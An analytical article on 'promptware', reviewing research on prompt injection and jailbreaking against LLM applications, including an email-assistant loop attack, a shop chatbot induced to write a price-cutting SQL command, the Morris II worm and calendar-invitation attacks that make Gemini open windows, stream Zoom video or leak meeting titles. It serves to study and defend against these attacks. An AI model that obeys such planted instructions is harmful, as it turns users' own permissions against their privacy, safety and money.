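# Promptware: Stav Cohen and Ben Nassi's concept of prompts that act as malware

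## What promptware means and why its authors compare it to malware

Promptware is input to an application's language model that makes the model carry out malicious activity with the application's permissions. It can arrive as an email, a calendar invitation or a chat message, and the part that affects the model is usually plain English. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) introduced the word in this sense, spelled "PromptWare", in *A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm*, and described promptware as a family of malware. Stav Cohen was at the Technion in Israel, Ron Bitton at the software company Intuit, and Ben Nassi at Cornell Tech and the Technion. Nassi later co-wrote two papers that changed what the word covers.

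Software engineers also use "promptware" in an unrelated sense, to mean programs that consist of natural-language prompts and run on a language model. *Promptware Engineering* (2025) is about how to build and test such programs.

### Applications that act on a model's output

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. In a plain chatbot, a person reads the output and decides what to do with it. In an LLM-powered application, software does this instead. Cohen and colleagues call this a "GenAI-powered application", meaning software that receives input from outside, places it in a prompt to the model, and chooses its next step based on the model's answer. In a simple email assistant, for example, the developer writes a fixed prompt asking the model to draft replies, the software adds the incoming email, and the model returns a draft.

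In a plan-and-execute application, more depends on the model. The software sends the model a task, descriptions of the available tools (such as a calendar search or a database query) and some example plans. The model returns a list of tasks, and the software runs them in order, passing the result of each to the next. Some of the tools are themselves calls to the model, and their answers can make the software continue, go back a step or switch to a new plan. Developers like this design because they don't have to write separate code for every request a user might make. The drawback is that the program's steps aren't fixed before the input arrives, and the input helps determine them.

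Prompt injection means placing an attacker's instructions in a model's input. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions in. In indirect injection, the attacker plants them in content that the application will read later, such as an email or a web page, and the user is the victim. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026) consider the indirect form more dangerous in practice, because one poisoned document can compromise every user whose application retrieves it. Jailbreaking means getting a model to do something it was trained or instructed to refuse, for instance by asking it to play a character with no rules.

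Injection works because models do not reliably separate instructions from data. The developer's prompt, the user's request and the text of a stranger's email reach the model as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and nothing in the architecture marks which parts are instructions. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research, who observes that a model only ever predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to give priority to some text, or label the untrusted parts, but in David C's view these methods try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none.

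Trained models do distinguish between speakers, but they rely partly on cues that an attacker can imitate. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, described research on this "role confusion" in June 2026. The researchers found that models assign text to a role, such as user or system, partly by its style. When they reworded attack text to look less like the text a model associates with a given role, while keeping the meaning the same to a human reader, average attack success in their dataset fell from 61% to 10%. Jailbreakers can exploit the same weakness. For example, text written as a policy statement led the open model gpt-oss-20b to override its safety training.

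### The 2024 argument

Cohen and colleagues conceded that jailbreaking chatbots posed little security risk to users, even though researchers had found many ways to do it. A jailbreak gave its user little, because anyone can search the web for dangerous information and nobody gains by making a chatbot insult them. In a March 2024 post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison had similarly written that the common harm was an embarrassing screenshot, and knew of no real crime that a jailbreak had made possible. Both judgements depend on how much the models of 2024 could offer beyond a search engine, so this premise may not hold for later models, but the rest of the argument does not depend on it.

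What changes the stakes is the application. The attack that Cohen and colleagues describe runs as follows:

1. The attacker's input reaches the application, which appends it to its own prompt and sends the whole to the model.
2. The input jailbreaks the model, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions.
3. Further commands in the input make the model return a particular output.
4. The application chooses its next step from that output, and so takes the step that the attacker wanted.

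Whoever controls the output therefore controls the application, within its permissions. An assistant with write access to a shop's database could perhaps alter a price list, but one that can only draft text could not. The attacker needs no code on the victim's machine and no stolen password, because the application already has the permissions and carries out the commands itself. Steps 2 and 3 give PromptWare its two parts, a jailbreak followed by commands. Cohen and colleagues built two demonstrations. In one, a single message sends an email assistant into an endless loop. In the other, a shop chatbot produces a database command for an unauthorised discount.

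An attacker who controls a model's output controls the application only if no safeguard limits what that output can do. A permission check or a request for human approval can prevent the attacker from taking over the application. Among other remedies, Cohen and colleagues propose capping the number of calls to the model, which would stop an endless loop from running up costs even though the model would still be compromised.

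They also called PromptWare "0-click polymorphic malware", though both adjectives need qualification. A zero-click attack succeeds without any action by the victim, such as opening a file. That fits an assistant that processes every incoming email automatically. It means little for the shop chatbot, where the attacker is the user and no victim is at a keyboard. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair attacked Google's Gemini assistants through calendar invitations and called the attacks "1/2-click". Strictly, these are one-click attacks because the victim must first ask about upcoming meetings or recent emails, but people do this several times a day.

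Polymorphic malware usually changes its own code from copy to copy so that antivirus signatures stop matching. Cohen and colleagues use "polymorphic" more loosely, to mean that an attacker can word the jailbreak and the commands in many ways and tailor them to the target. The prompt does not change on its own, but the result for a defender is much the same. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword the same instruction endlessly.

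### How the definition changed

In their 2025 paper, Nassi and colleagues dropped the jailbreak from the 2024 definition of promptware. They define promptware as prompts engineered to behave like malware, and also describe it more broadly as an input, "whether text, image, or audio", that manipulates a model's behaviour while it runs. Removing the jailbreak was a bigger change than mentioning images and audio, which the 2024 paper had already allowed for. Taken literally, the broader description covers any manipulation of any chatbot, including the pranks that the 2024 argument had set aside as harmless.

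The 2026 definition is narrower again. Nassi and colleagues, who now included the security writer Bruce Schneier, define promptware as any input that someone supplies to an LLM-based application to exploit the model and trigger malicious activity in the application's context and through its permissions. A revised version of the paper shortens this to "prompt-initiated malware" and excludes memory-corruption exploits, which attack a program by overwriting parts of its memory, as in a buffer overflow, and would work regardless of how the model interpreted the text.

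The 2026 definition's reference to intent also excludes accidental prompt injections. In June 2024, Willison described a chatbot that drew on the documentation for software Willison had written. It began to answer questions as a witty gerbil because the documentation included an example prompt asking for one. The mechanism was the same as in an attack, but this was not promptware under the 2026 definition because nobody intended an attack.

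It is still partly unclear which attacks count as promptware. The 2026 paper's history of such attacks starts with "early promptware attacks against chatbots", which aimed to extract information that models refuse to give. The paper adds that these attacks had limited security impact because the information was generally available elsewhere. The 2024 paper set these same cases aside to explain why applications are different.

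### Whether promptware needs a jailbreak

The 2026 paper treats injection and jailbreaking as successive steps of one attack, two of the seven stages in its revised model. Injection gets the attacker's text into the model's input. Jailbreaking then corresponds to privilege escalation, the step in a conventional intrusion where an attacker moves from a limited account to a more powerful one. For a language model, the "privilege" is the set of things it can do but is trained to refuse.

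Nassi and colleagues grant, though, that injection alone is enough when the injected instructions request something the model would do anyway. This exception matters more than their brief treatment of it suggests, because most of what an assistant does is ordinary work, such as forwarding an email or deleting a calendar entry. Safety training gives a model no reason to refuse such requests, and whether they are harmful depends on who made them.

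Willison defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that works by joining untrusted input to the developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters inside the model. An attack that doesn't join trusted and untrusted text isn't prompt injection. In the standard example, a personal assistant receives an email asking it to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outsider. A vendor's filter trained on jailbreaks might block a disguised request for a napalm recipe but let this email through.

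By that test, the 2024 attack is primarily prompt injection and secondarily jailbreaking. It starts when the application joins the attacker's text to its own prompt, and its harm comes from what the application can do. The paper's title, which refers to a "jailbroken GenAI model", therefore emphasizes the wrong thing. A jailbroken model can cause substantial harm in an application, but so can a model with its safety training intact if the request looks innocent. Cohen and colleagues wanted the paper to raise awareness of the need to secure models against jailbreaking, and they list a jailbreak detector among their countermeasures. Such a detector would do little against the email asking for sales figures.

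The title is defensible if "jailbreaking" is read broadly, to include making a model disregard the developer's instructions as well as its safety training. Nearly every injection that diverts an application would then count as a jailbreak, and the word would no longer describe anything distinct enough for a separate filter to detect. In practice, injection and jailbreaking do overlap. The 2026 paper lists an order to disregard earlier instructions both as an early form of direct injection and as the first jailbreaking technique. Willison accepts the overlap because many chat applications keep some of their safety rules in a prompt, which an injection can override, and because jailbreaking methods can defeat some defences against injection.

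### Malware, SQL injection and the confused deputy

Malware is software written to harm the system it runs on or that system's users. An attacker likewise writes promptware in advance, and it takes effect inside someone else's system, using that system's permissions. It can also spread. Earlier in 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi had built what they called an AI worm, a prompt that makes an email assistant copy it into outgoing messages. By 2025, Nassi and colleagues could cite published prompts that behaved like other kinds of malware, including programs that steal data and bots that receive commands from a remote server.

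The malware comparison works best for indirect injection, where hostile content sits in a victim's mailbox or calendar until the assistant reads it. It works poorly for direct injection because a customer who talks a shop's chatbot into a discount, for example, hasn't infected anyone. A security engineer would more naturally say the customer exploited a faulty service.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older comparison than the one with malware. Programs use SQL to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. Willison chose the name because prompt injection seemed to involve the same mistake, in which a program joins untrusted text to trusted instructions.

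Nassi and colleagues argue that promptware otherwise differs from SQL injection. It targets a language model rather than a database. A model may respond differently to the same prompt, while a database executes the same command the same way every time. They also see the damage from SQL injection as largely confined to the database, whereas promptware can reach anything the application can.

The contrast in reach is the weakest of these. As David C notes, SQL injection can let an attacker run code as the database server, not just read or change a table. Determinism is a real difference, but it also weakens the malware comparison, because a machine executes ordinary malware exactly as written. A prompt that works may stop working when the application moves to a new model version, even if nothing else changes.

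David C calls the SQL comparison dangerous for a different reason, which is that it leads developers to expect a complete fix. SQL injection can be prevented with parameterised queries, where the developer sends the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so the database engine can never interpret it as an instruction. By David C's account, these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites. A model has no equivalent channel, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and a developer who expects one may build an application that is safe only if it arrives.

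David C would rather treat prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem than as code injection. This points to an objection to "promptware" as a category, although David C does not discuss the word. A prompt is not self-contained code. It does nothing until an application reads it, passes it to a model and acts on the answer, so the developer has made any resulting damage possible. The confused deputy is a long-established type of vulnerability in which a component with high privileges makes a request on behalf of someone with low ones. A language model is an "inherently confusable" deputy, and the remedy is to limit what it can do. David C recommends, for example, that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools that the developer would give to a stranger.

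In 2024, Cohen and colleagues anticipated the objection that a properly secured database would reject the shop chatbot's command. They answered that this was a separate issue, since they had set out to show that a prompt could lead the model to produce the command. That answer is fair given their aim, but the actual harm still depends on how the application is designed, which was the objection.

Nassi and colleagues gave a stronger reply in 2026, arguing that the weakness belongs to the architecture of language models, so an application's developer cannot remove it with a patch. They write that natural language "has become the malicious code itself". They also argue that "prompt injection" has become a catch-all for attacks that now involve several steps, and that a defender who assumes the first step will succeed can still block a later one. Yet they accept much of the case about design.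 The developer decides which tools the application has, how far its permissions extend and whether a person must confirm its actions, and Nassi and colleagues write that how bad an attack can get depends on these choices.

CaMeL, a defence that Google DeepMind published in 2025, suggests how much system design alone can achieve. It turns the user's request into a small program in which every tool call is explicit, tracks which data came from untrusted sources, and blocks an action or asks the user about it when such data would steer it somewhere it should not go. Willison called it the first mitigation for prompt injection claimed to offer strong guarantees. The model that reads the hostile text is as easily confused as any other, but it has no tools. CaMeL's developers do not consider the problem solved, because somebody has to write and maintain the security policies, and users who face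 constant requests for approval may start agreeing to everything.

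## The two attacks shown in the 2024 paper

Cohen and colleagues ran both of their 2024 demonstrations on small applications they had written. The attacks differ mainly in what the attacker must know. An attacker needs to know how the email assistant works to cause the loop, but needs no such knowledge to attack the shop chatbot, because the model itself identifies what damage is possible.

### The email loop

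The email assistant uses ReWOO, a plan-and-execute framework whose plans contain placeholders for results that don't exist yet. The developer instructed it to read an incoming email, find a date if the sender wants a meeting, write a reply, check that the reply is safe, and send it. The model turned these instructions into four tasks: find a date, write the reply, check it (making it safe if necessary), and send it.

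Cohen and colleagues treat such a plan as a finite state machine, which describes a program as a set of states (here, the tasks) with rules for moving between them. In this assistant, the model checks whether a reply is safe. If it is, the program moves to the sending task. Otherwise, the program moves to a rephrasing task and then back to the check. This loop exists only because the developer added a safety measure, and nothing limits how many times it can repeat.

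To find the loop, an attacker has to learn what prompts the application sends to the model. If the prompts are in software that runs on the user's device, the attacker can download the software, decompile it and read them. Otherwise, a prompt-leakage attack may get the model to reveal them. The model writes a new plan for each email, so neither method reveals the plan, and the attacker has to count on the model writing the same one again.

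The attack email opens with an ordinary request for a meeting. It then gives the model a new role and instructions to begin anything it writes with a copy of the attack passage and to write about the political climate in the United States. The checker treats political discussion as unsafe. The copied passage keeps the program in the loop by putting the attacker's instructions into the draft, so the rephrasing call also receives them and returns another copy with more politics. Without the copied passage, the rephrasing task could remove the politics and the next check would pass.

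Cohen and colleagues call this an adversarial self-replicating prompt. If G is the model, x is the prompt and ∥ means that two pieces of text are joined, the prompt takes one of two forms:

- G(x) → x. The output is identical to the input, which already contains the harmful content. An example is a spam picture with instructions hidden in it.
- G(w ∥ x ∥ y) → payload ∥ x. The prompt sits between other pieces of text, w and y, and the model returns some harmful content, the payload, along with the prompt.

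The email attack takes the second form, with the political text as its payload. The definition comes from *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024), which had presented the email worm Morris II five months earlier. The worm was named after the Morris worm of 1988. In its text version, an assistant stored the hostile email, later retrieved it as background for a new message, and copied it into that message, which then infected the recipient's assistant. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi ran the worm only in a laboratory, against assistants they had built.

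In the loop attack, the prompt only needs to reach the next model call, not another user. The program looks up a free date in the calendar and prompts the model to write a reply. The model returns a copy of the attack passage followed by a paragraph on party divisions and the midterm elections. This reply fails the program's check, so the program has the model rephrase it. The rephrased version repeats the passage, adds more about the elections, and also fails. Because this cycle continues, the program never reaches the sending task. The sender gets no answer, and the application's owner pays for every call.

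The checking call reads the same hostile passage as the writing calls, yet it must keep giving an accurate verdict for the loop to continue. Cohen and colleagues do not explain why the passage took control of some calls but not this one. Perhaps the program counts any answer other than a clear "safe" as a failure.

### What the loop costs

If the calendar search needs no model call, the program makes one call for the plan, one for the reply, and two for each turn of the loop (a check and a rephrasing), so n turns take 2 + 2n calls. A normal email takes three calls, for the plan, the reply and one successful check. If the developer stops the loop after ten turns, the hostile email takes 22 calls, about seven times as many as a normal one. Without a cap, a thousand turns would take 2,002 calls.

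The loop might not run forever, because it ends as soon as one rephrased draft passes the check. If each rephrased draft has a 90% chance of failing the check, the average run lasts ten turns, and at 99% it lasts a hundred. The 2024 paper prints the outputs of the first two writing calls but doesn't report how long the loop lasted.

In a later version of the worm paper, Cohen and colleagues tested how well such prompts survive by passing the worm along simulated chains of 20 employees, using real emails from the energy company Enron and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model. Until the 11th hop, the model both copied the prompt exactly and carried out its malicious task more than 90% of the time. By the 20th, that rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model was reading. In a comparison of models, the rate stayed near 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell to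 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These figures suggest that calling the loop "infinite" was an assumption, though they don't transfer directly, because in the loop the model rephrases a draft and an inexact copy might still work.

Other researchers had measured a similar attack a month before the PromptWare paper appeared. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to make LLM agents repeat actions or take irrelevant ones, and reported failure rates above 80% in several scenarios. Their loops ran until the agent reached its maximum number of iterations. They also note that agents often get stuck in loops without any attacker, so the attack makes an existing fault more likely. *LoopTrap* (2026) describes an attack that learns from failed attempts and adapts its text to the agent's task. It kept agents working for two to four times the usual number of steps.

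### Whether the loop needed a jailbreak

The loop is a prompt injection attack, although the 2024 paper presents it as an example of the harm a jailbroken model can do. It depends on the model following instructions in the email, and continuing to follow them when the developer prompts it for a safer draft. The payload contains nothing a model would normally refuse, since chatbots write about American politics whenever a user asks.

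The loop counts as a jailbreak only in the broad sense accepted by Nassi and colleagues, which includes defying the developer's prompt. The attack email does use role-play, a common jailbreaking method, to achieve this.

Cohen and colleagues don't report testing a version of the email that drops the role-play and asks only for the copied passage and the political paragraph. The attack in *Breaking Agents* suggests that a plainer version might have worked. In the simplest form of that attack, Zhang and colleagues told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and repeat its last action a set number of times. They deliberately avoided requests that were obviously harmful or against policy.

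### The shop chatbot and the six steps

One objection to the email attack is that most developers keep their prompts secret. Cohen and colleagues designed the Advanced PromptWare Threat (APwT) to answer it. The attacker sends general questions that would suit almost any application, and the model fills in the details from the information the application has given it. The name refers to the "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a skilled intruder who works through a network in stages. The APwT also works in stages, but nothing in this demonstration persists after the application has handled the attacker's message.

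The target is a chatbot for an online shop, also built on ReWOO. It has three tools, which write a database query in SQL, run the query and format the answer. When a customer asks for a watch under $200, the chatbot searches the product table and returns the result. To write such queries, the model needs to know what the database contains, so the developer's prompt describes its two tables. "Products" holds each item's name, description, price and shipping price, and whether it is in stock. "Accounts" holds user names, balances, shipping addresses and phone numbers.

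The attacker, posing as a customer, sends one message made up of a jailbreak found online and a series of numbered questions. The six steps went as follows:

1. **Privilege escalation.** The jailbreak gives the model a persona that has no rules and must answer every question.
2. **Finding the context.** Asked what kind of assistant it had been, the model correctly described a shopping assistant. It also mentioned a customer's request about product 695, which appears nowhere in the printed attack message.
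3. **Finding the assets.** Asked what sensitive information was available, the model listed names, addresses and phone numbers, along with credit card numbers, bank details, browsing histories, private messages and medical records.
4. **Listing possible damage.** The message asked for at least three actions that would benefit the user financially and might harm the system. The model suggested changing prices or stock, bypassing security, altering user data, manipulating search results and exploiting other weaknesses.
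5. **Choosing.** The model picked the price change, on the grounds that it would help the customer buy something while reducing the shop's revenue.
6. **Execution.** The model wrote an SQL command that multiplied the price of every product by 0.9.

The command had no condition limiting it to one product or customer, so it would have given the whole shop's clientele a 10% discount.

All the printed answers come from a single model response. Cohen and colleagues describe the prompt as a memory unit that gathers information as the attack proceeds, which here means that the model's earlier answers were already in the text when it wrote the later ones. The planning call had also received the hostile message but had still produced the usual three-task plan. Following that plan, the application passed the customer's message to the query-writing call, where the attack took effect, so the model did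 not have to copy the prompt.

The list of assets is the weakest part of the demonstration. It included card numbers, bank details and medical records, but the two tables in the prompt contained none of these. The model had invented much of its reconnaissance, probably by naming the kinds of data that people usually call sensitive. The attack still worked because the final command needed only the names of the product table and its price column, which were both in the developer's prompt. An attack that depended on the invented data, such as one to steal card numbers, would have failed.

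The word "autonomous" also overstates how freely the model chose. The attacker didn't name a discount, but did ask for something that would benefit the customer financially and fit the expected output. The model's task was to write SQL for a table of prices, so this request led fairly directly to a price change.

An appendix gives a variant that asks the model to treat the questions as notes and return only the chosen action. This would make the attack harder to spot in the chatbot's output. It would also avoid a problem with the printed version, where the command follows several paragraphs of prose and the program has to extract it before the database can run it.

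### The limits of the 2024 evidence

Cohen and colleagues chose the tools, prompts and permissions in both applications, though they say they followed published advice on how to build them. They had good reason not to attack a live shop, but the demonstrations can't show how many real applications had an uncapped safety loop or a chatbot that could change prices.

The paper also gives no success rates, reports no repeated trials, and doesn't name the model that produced the printed answers. In the notes to the published code, titled *A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Real Harm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi ask users to obtain access keys for both OpenAI and Google services but don't specify a model. They add that the shop attack had different outcomes in different experiments. Sometimes it changed the user's balance or the discount on particular items, and other times it leaked data or deleted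 a user. They don't say how often each outcome occurred or how often the attack failed.

This variety supports the claim that the model determines the damage during the attack. It is also a drawback for the attacker, who may want a discount but get a deleted account instead.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) grades evidence about attacks on AI agents by a stricter standard. A laboratory result counts as a controlled demonstration only if researchers built the attack deliberately and measured its performance. The two 2024 attacks meet the first condition but not the second. They are worked examples that show a model could produce these outputs at least once.

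Cohen and colleagues took the shop chatbot's command itself as proof that a prompt could make the model carry out the six steps on its own in an application the attacker knew nothing about. It is still fair to object that a secured database would refuse the command, since a developer whose chatbot only searches for products could give it a read-only account.

The command shows that general questions were enough to get a harmful output, but the six steps may not have been necessary. The paper includes no trial in which a customer simply asks the chatbot to lower its prices, with or without the jailbreak. If that had also worked, the reconnaissance would have added little in this case, although it could still matter in an application whose purpose is harder to guess.

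### The four countermeasures

Cohen and colleagues propose four defences but test none of them in the paper. Judging by the printed prompts, they would have worked unevenly against the two attacks:

| Countermeasure | Email loop | Shop chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit the length of user input | Little use, since the hostile email has fewer than 100 words | Useful, since the attack text has several hundred words and a normal request may need only a sentence |
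| Limit the number of model calls | Stops the loop | No use, since the attack needs no extra calls |
| Detect jailbreaks | Could catch the role-play, but might miss a plainer version | Could catch the persona, which comes from a public jailbreak |
| Detect self-replicating prompts | Targets the copying that keeps the loop going | Little use, since the printed message doesn't ask for a copy |

The call limit is the simplest of these. Cohen and colleagues suggest a rate limit, but limiting calls per minute would only slow the loop down, whereas a cap on turns per email would end it. A single allowance shared by all users would protect the owner's budget, but an attacker could use it up and leave everyone else without a working assistant.

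Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in the later version of the worm paper that jailbreak detectors have trouble with wording they haven't seen before. Loops are particularly hard to detect because the request itself can look harmless. Zhang and colleagues asked models to check incoming instructions for signs of their attack, and the models caught it less reliably than they caught openly harmful requests.

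Replication detection is the only one of the four that the team later built and tested. Their "Virtual Donkey" compares the model's output with each email it has read and raises an alarm if too much of the text matches. In the team's tests on the Enron emails, it caught every worm and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of ordinary emails. It also performed well against jailbreaks it had not seen in training, but less consistently on a different collection of emails. In a 2025 conference version, Cohen and colleagues renamed the detector DonkeyRail and reported a false-alarm rate of 1.7% and a delay of less than 40 milliseconds.

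They had not tested the Virtual Donkey against attackers who knew about it and adapted their prompts. It might also need adjusting for the email assistant in the 2024 demonstration, because a rephrased draft normally shares much of its wording with the original.

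## The 2025 study of Google's Gemini assistants

After the 2024 demonstrations on their own test programs, Nassi and Cohen studied a commercial product. On 22 February 2025, they and Or Yair, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, told Google that a calendar invitation could hijack its Gemini assistants. They published the work that August as *Invitation Is All You Need!*, which covers Gemini's web and mobile applications and Google Assistant.

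Nassi and colleagues describe an attacker who needs an ordinary computer, the victim's email address and a way to share something with the victim. They wanted to refute a belief they saw in the industry that attacking a deployed AI system takes inside knowledge, expensive hardware and machine learning expertise.

### From an invitation to an action

Gemini's assistants are plan-and-execute applications with several parts. An orchestrator, which at the time was a model such as Gemini 2.0 Flash or 1.5 Pro, talks to the user and plans the work. It hands each task to an agent with tools for one service, such as Google Calendar, Gmail or Google Home. A typical attack runs as follows:

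1. The attacker sends a calendar invitation with instructions in its title, or an email with instructions in its subject line.
2. The user asks an ordinary question, such as "what are my next events?" The orchestrator starts the Calendar agent, which fetches the events, including the hostile title.
3. The agent returns the list to the orchestrator. The title is now in the context of the conversation, and the attacker has worded it to look like a request from the user. It tells Gemini to wait until the user says something like "thanks".
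4. The user thanks Gemini. The orchestrator still has the instructions in its context, so it starts the Google Home agent, which opens the windows.

The wait in step 3 got around two of Gemini's guardrails. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent's context was private, with only its output going back to the orchestrator. A compromised Calendar agent therefore couldn't start the Google Home agent itself. But its output included the hostile title, and when the user next spoke, the orchestrator read the whole conversation, planned again and started the Google Home agent. The first guardrail allowed this because it didn't check whether the reason for starting an agent came from the user or from a stranger's invitation.

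The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already used this technique, called delayed tool invocation, to plant false entries in Gemini's memory. The delay also makes the attack harder for the user to understand, because the windows open after a "thank you" rather than after the question about the calendar.

The user's settings determine whether the invitation appears in the calendar. Google lets users show invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond by email. Nassi and colleagues assume most people keep the default. They also point out that a spouse, colleague or former friend may already count as a known sender.

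### The five threat classes

The study sorts 14 attack scenarios into five classes:

| Class | What the attacker can use | Example outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short-term context poisoning | The assistant's replies during one session | Google Assistant reads out a false diagnosis and a torrent of abuse |
| Long-term memory poisoning | The assistant's saved information, which lasts across sessions | Gemini repeats disinformation in later conversations |
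| Tool misuse | Other tools of the agent that read the hostile text | The Calendar agent deletes a random event |
| Automatic agent invocation | A different agent | The Google Home agent opens the user's windows |
| Automatic app invocation | Other applications on the phone | Zoom joins the attacker's meeting and streams video of the user |

The five classes are closer to stages than to separate kinds of attack. All of them begin with short-term context poisoning, and the other four differ in how far the attacker gets from there. Each further stage also gives the attacker new permissions. For example, the Calendar agent cannot control windows, but another agent can. Neither agent can turn on a camera, but Zoom can.

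Nassi and colleagues call the last class on-device lateral movement, because the attack spreads from the assistant to other applications on the same phone. Their earlier worm, Morris II, spread between different users' assistants. The phone attacks work only on Android and use Gemini's Utilities agent, which can open links and applications. In their 2026 paper, Nassi and colleagues classify the Zoom attack as spyware and note that it has no channel for the attacker to send further commands.

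By making Gemini open a page in the web browser, the attacker could also start a file download or estimate the phone's location from its internet address. To steal data, the researchers sent two invitations. One made Gemini compose a web address containing the titles of the user's meetings, and the other made it open that address, which delivered six titles to a server that logged the request. A similar attack by email leaked only the subject line of one message, but the researchers call it "exfiltration of a user's emails" and give it the highest privacy rating.

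### How the study scored the risk

The method comes from threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), part of the car-security standard ISO/SAE 21434. Nassi and colleagues rate each threat's impact and likelihood, then look up the combination in a matrix. Impact is the worst rating in any of four areas: money, daily operations, safety and privacy. For example, opening the windows rates as severe for safety, because a burglar could climb in. It rates as critical for privacy, because someone could photograph the user at home, so its overall impact is critical.

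Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. The study gives nearly all the attacks the same scores, then estimates new ones for an assistant with a set of proposed mitigations:

| Factor | Original attacks | With mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of GPUs) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (an AI expert) |
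| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (details of the defences) |
| Preparation time | 3 (under a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User interaction | 2 (a common question) | 2 (a common question) |
| Average | 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5 | 7 ÷ 6 = 1.17 |
| Rating | Very likely (2.4 or more) | Unlikely (0.6 to just under 1.2) |

Phishing is the exception among the original attacks because the user has to type in a password or card number. It therefore scores 0 for interaction and averages 2.17, or "likely".

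Both averages are so close to a cut-off that changing one factor by one point, which moves the average by 0.17, is enough to change either rating. This hardly matters in the first case. An average of 2.33 would make the attacks "likely" and lower "critical" risks to "very high" in the matrix, but every risk rated high or above would stay at least high.

The second case is much more fragile. One extra point would bring the average to 1.33, or "moderately likely", and return six risks from medium to high, including the Zoom stream and the opened windows. The study's conclusion that mitigations could reduce the risk to between very low and medium therefore depends on a margin of 0.03. The researchers also based the scores on their own judgement, without building the defences and trying to break them.

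The closeness comes partly from the study's own scale. ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe a way to score feasibility, but Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, reproduce one of its examples, which adds up five unequally weighted factors and leaves out user interaction. A low total means an easy attack. The original Gemini attacks would total at most 6, and anything up to 13 counts as highly feasible. With the mitigated assumptions, the total would be at least 34, and 25 is enough for "very low" feasibility. Neither total is near a boundary, so the direction of the study's finding doesn't depend on its arithmetic, though it still depends on the assumptions.

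One of those assumptions may not hold for long. Breier and Hou observe that the first attack on a hardware component can take weeks or months to develop, while anyone repeating it needs only the published procedure and the same equipment. Prompts are even easier to copy. If someone published a prompt that got past the defences, later attackers would face roughly the original conditions, and the average would return to 2.5 until Google blocked that prompt.

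### The 73% figure

According to the abstract, 73% of the analysed threats pose a high to critical risk. The text lists four critical, two very high and four high risks among the 14 threats, or 71%. The difference most likely arises because the study's table has separate rows for the calendar and email versions of the Zoom attack. Counting both gives 11 of 15, or 73%.

The discrepancy is small, but the paper's statement that it demonstrates 14 scenarios needs a larger correction, because Nassi and colleagues did not demonstrate three of them. For disinformation, they rely on Rehberger's earlier work. They infer phishing from the spam attack, in which Gemini recommended a Kickstarter project and showed a link to it, since the link could as easily lead to a fake login page. The worm requires a larger inference. It would have to collect the user's contacts from stolen emails, send them to the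 attacker's server and generate new hostile emails to those contacts, whereas the email demonstration leaked one subject line. The website that Nassi, Cohen and Yair made for the study lists nine outcomes, which do not include disinformation, phishing or the worm.

Leaving out all three gives 8 high-to-critical risks among 11, which is still 73%. But this percentage is a poor measure of the danger to an average user, because it depends on how the researchers drew up their list. For example, they count windows, boiler and lights as three threats, although each uses the same agent in the same way. Some ratings are also inconsistent. The researchers describe the impact of disinformation as minor, which should make it a medium risk on their matrix, but they report it as low.

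"Very likely" can also mislead, because the six factors measure how easy an attack is for someone who wants to carry it out, not how many people try. The researchers ran all the experiments on their own accounts, for good ethical reasons, and the paper reports no success rates. Their videos are good evidence that Google's deployed products could carry out these actions, but not of how often an attack would work on a stranger.

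### The proposed mitigations

The lower scores assume that an assistant combines five defences:

- **Context isolation** keeps each agent's context private, so that agents share only their output with the orchestrator.
- **Chaining prevention** lets only the orchestrator start agents, with a limit of one per model call. An agent also needs the user's confirmation to use a second tool in the same call.
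- **Input and output validation** applies fixed rules, such as a list of offensive words or a search for the @ sign that calls an agent.
- **Control flow integrity** stops the assistant from starting agents once it has read outside data, or makes it ask the user first.
- **A/B testing** runs a request with and without the outside data and asks for confirmation if the outcomes differ.

The first two would have done little against the delayed attacks. Gemini already isolated its agents' contexts and let only the orchestrator start agents. A limit of one agent per model call doesn't help either when the second agent starts in a later call. The prompts printed in the study for the Zoom and download attacks do not contain an @ sign.

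Control flow integrity is more promising because it addresses the actual fault: a stranger's text can decide what the assistant does. CaMeL, the Google DeepMind defence, works on a similar principle. The restriction would have to last for the rest of the conversation, though. If it covered only the reply about the calendar, the attacker could again wait for the user to say thanks. But a lasting restriction would also interrupt legitimate requests, such as opening a meeting link from the user's own calendar.

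A/B testing has similar strength and overhead, and it needs a second run of the model. Despite these differences, the study gives all five threat classes the same likelihood after mitigation. Chaining prevention is the only defence against tool misuse, while all five defences apply to automatic agent invocation.

Nassi and colleagues also recommend a countdown with a cancel button before some actions, a notice after each action and a way to undo it. They leave these out of the scores because a countdown relies on the user to notice the attack, and the others help only after the damage has happened. Some actions, such as streaming video, can't be undone.

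### Google's response

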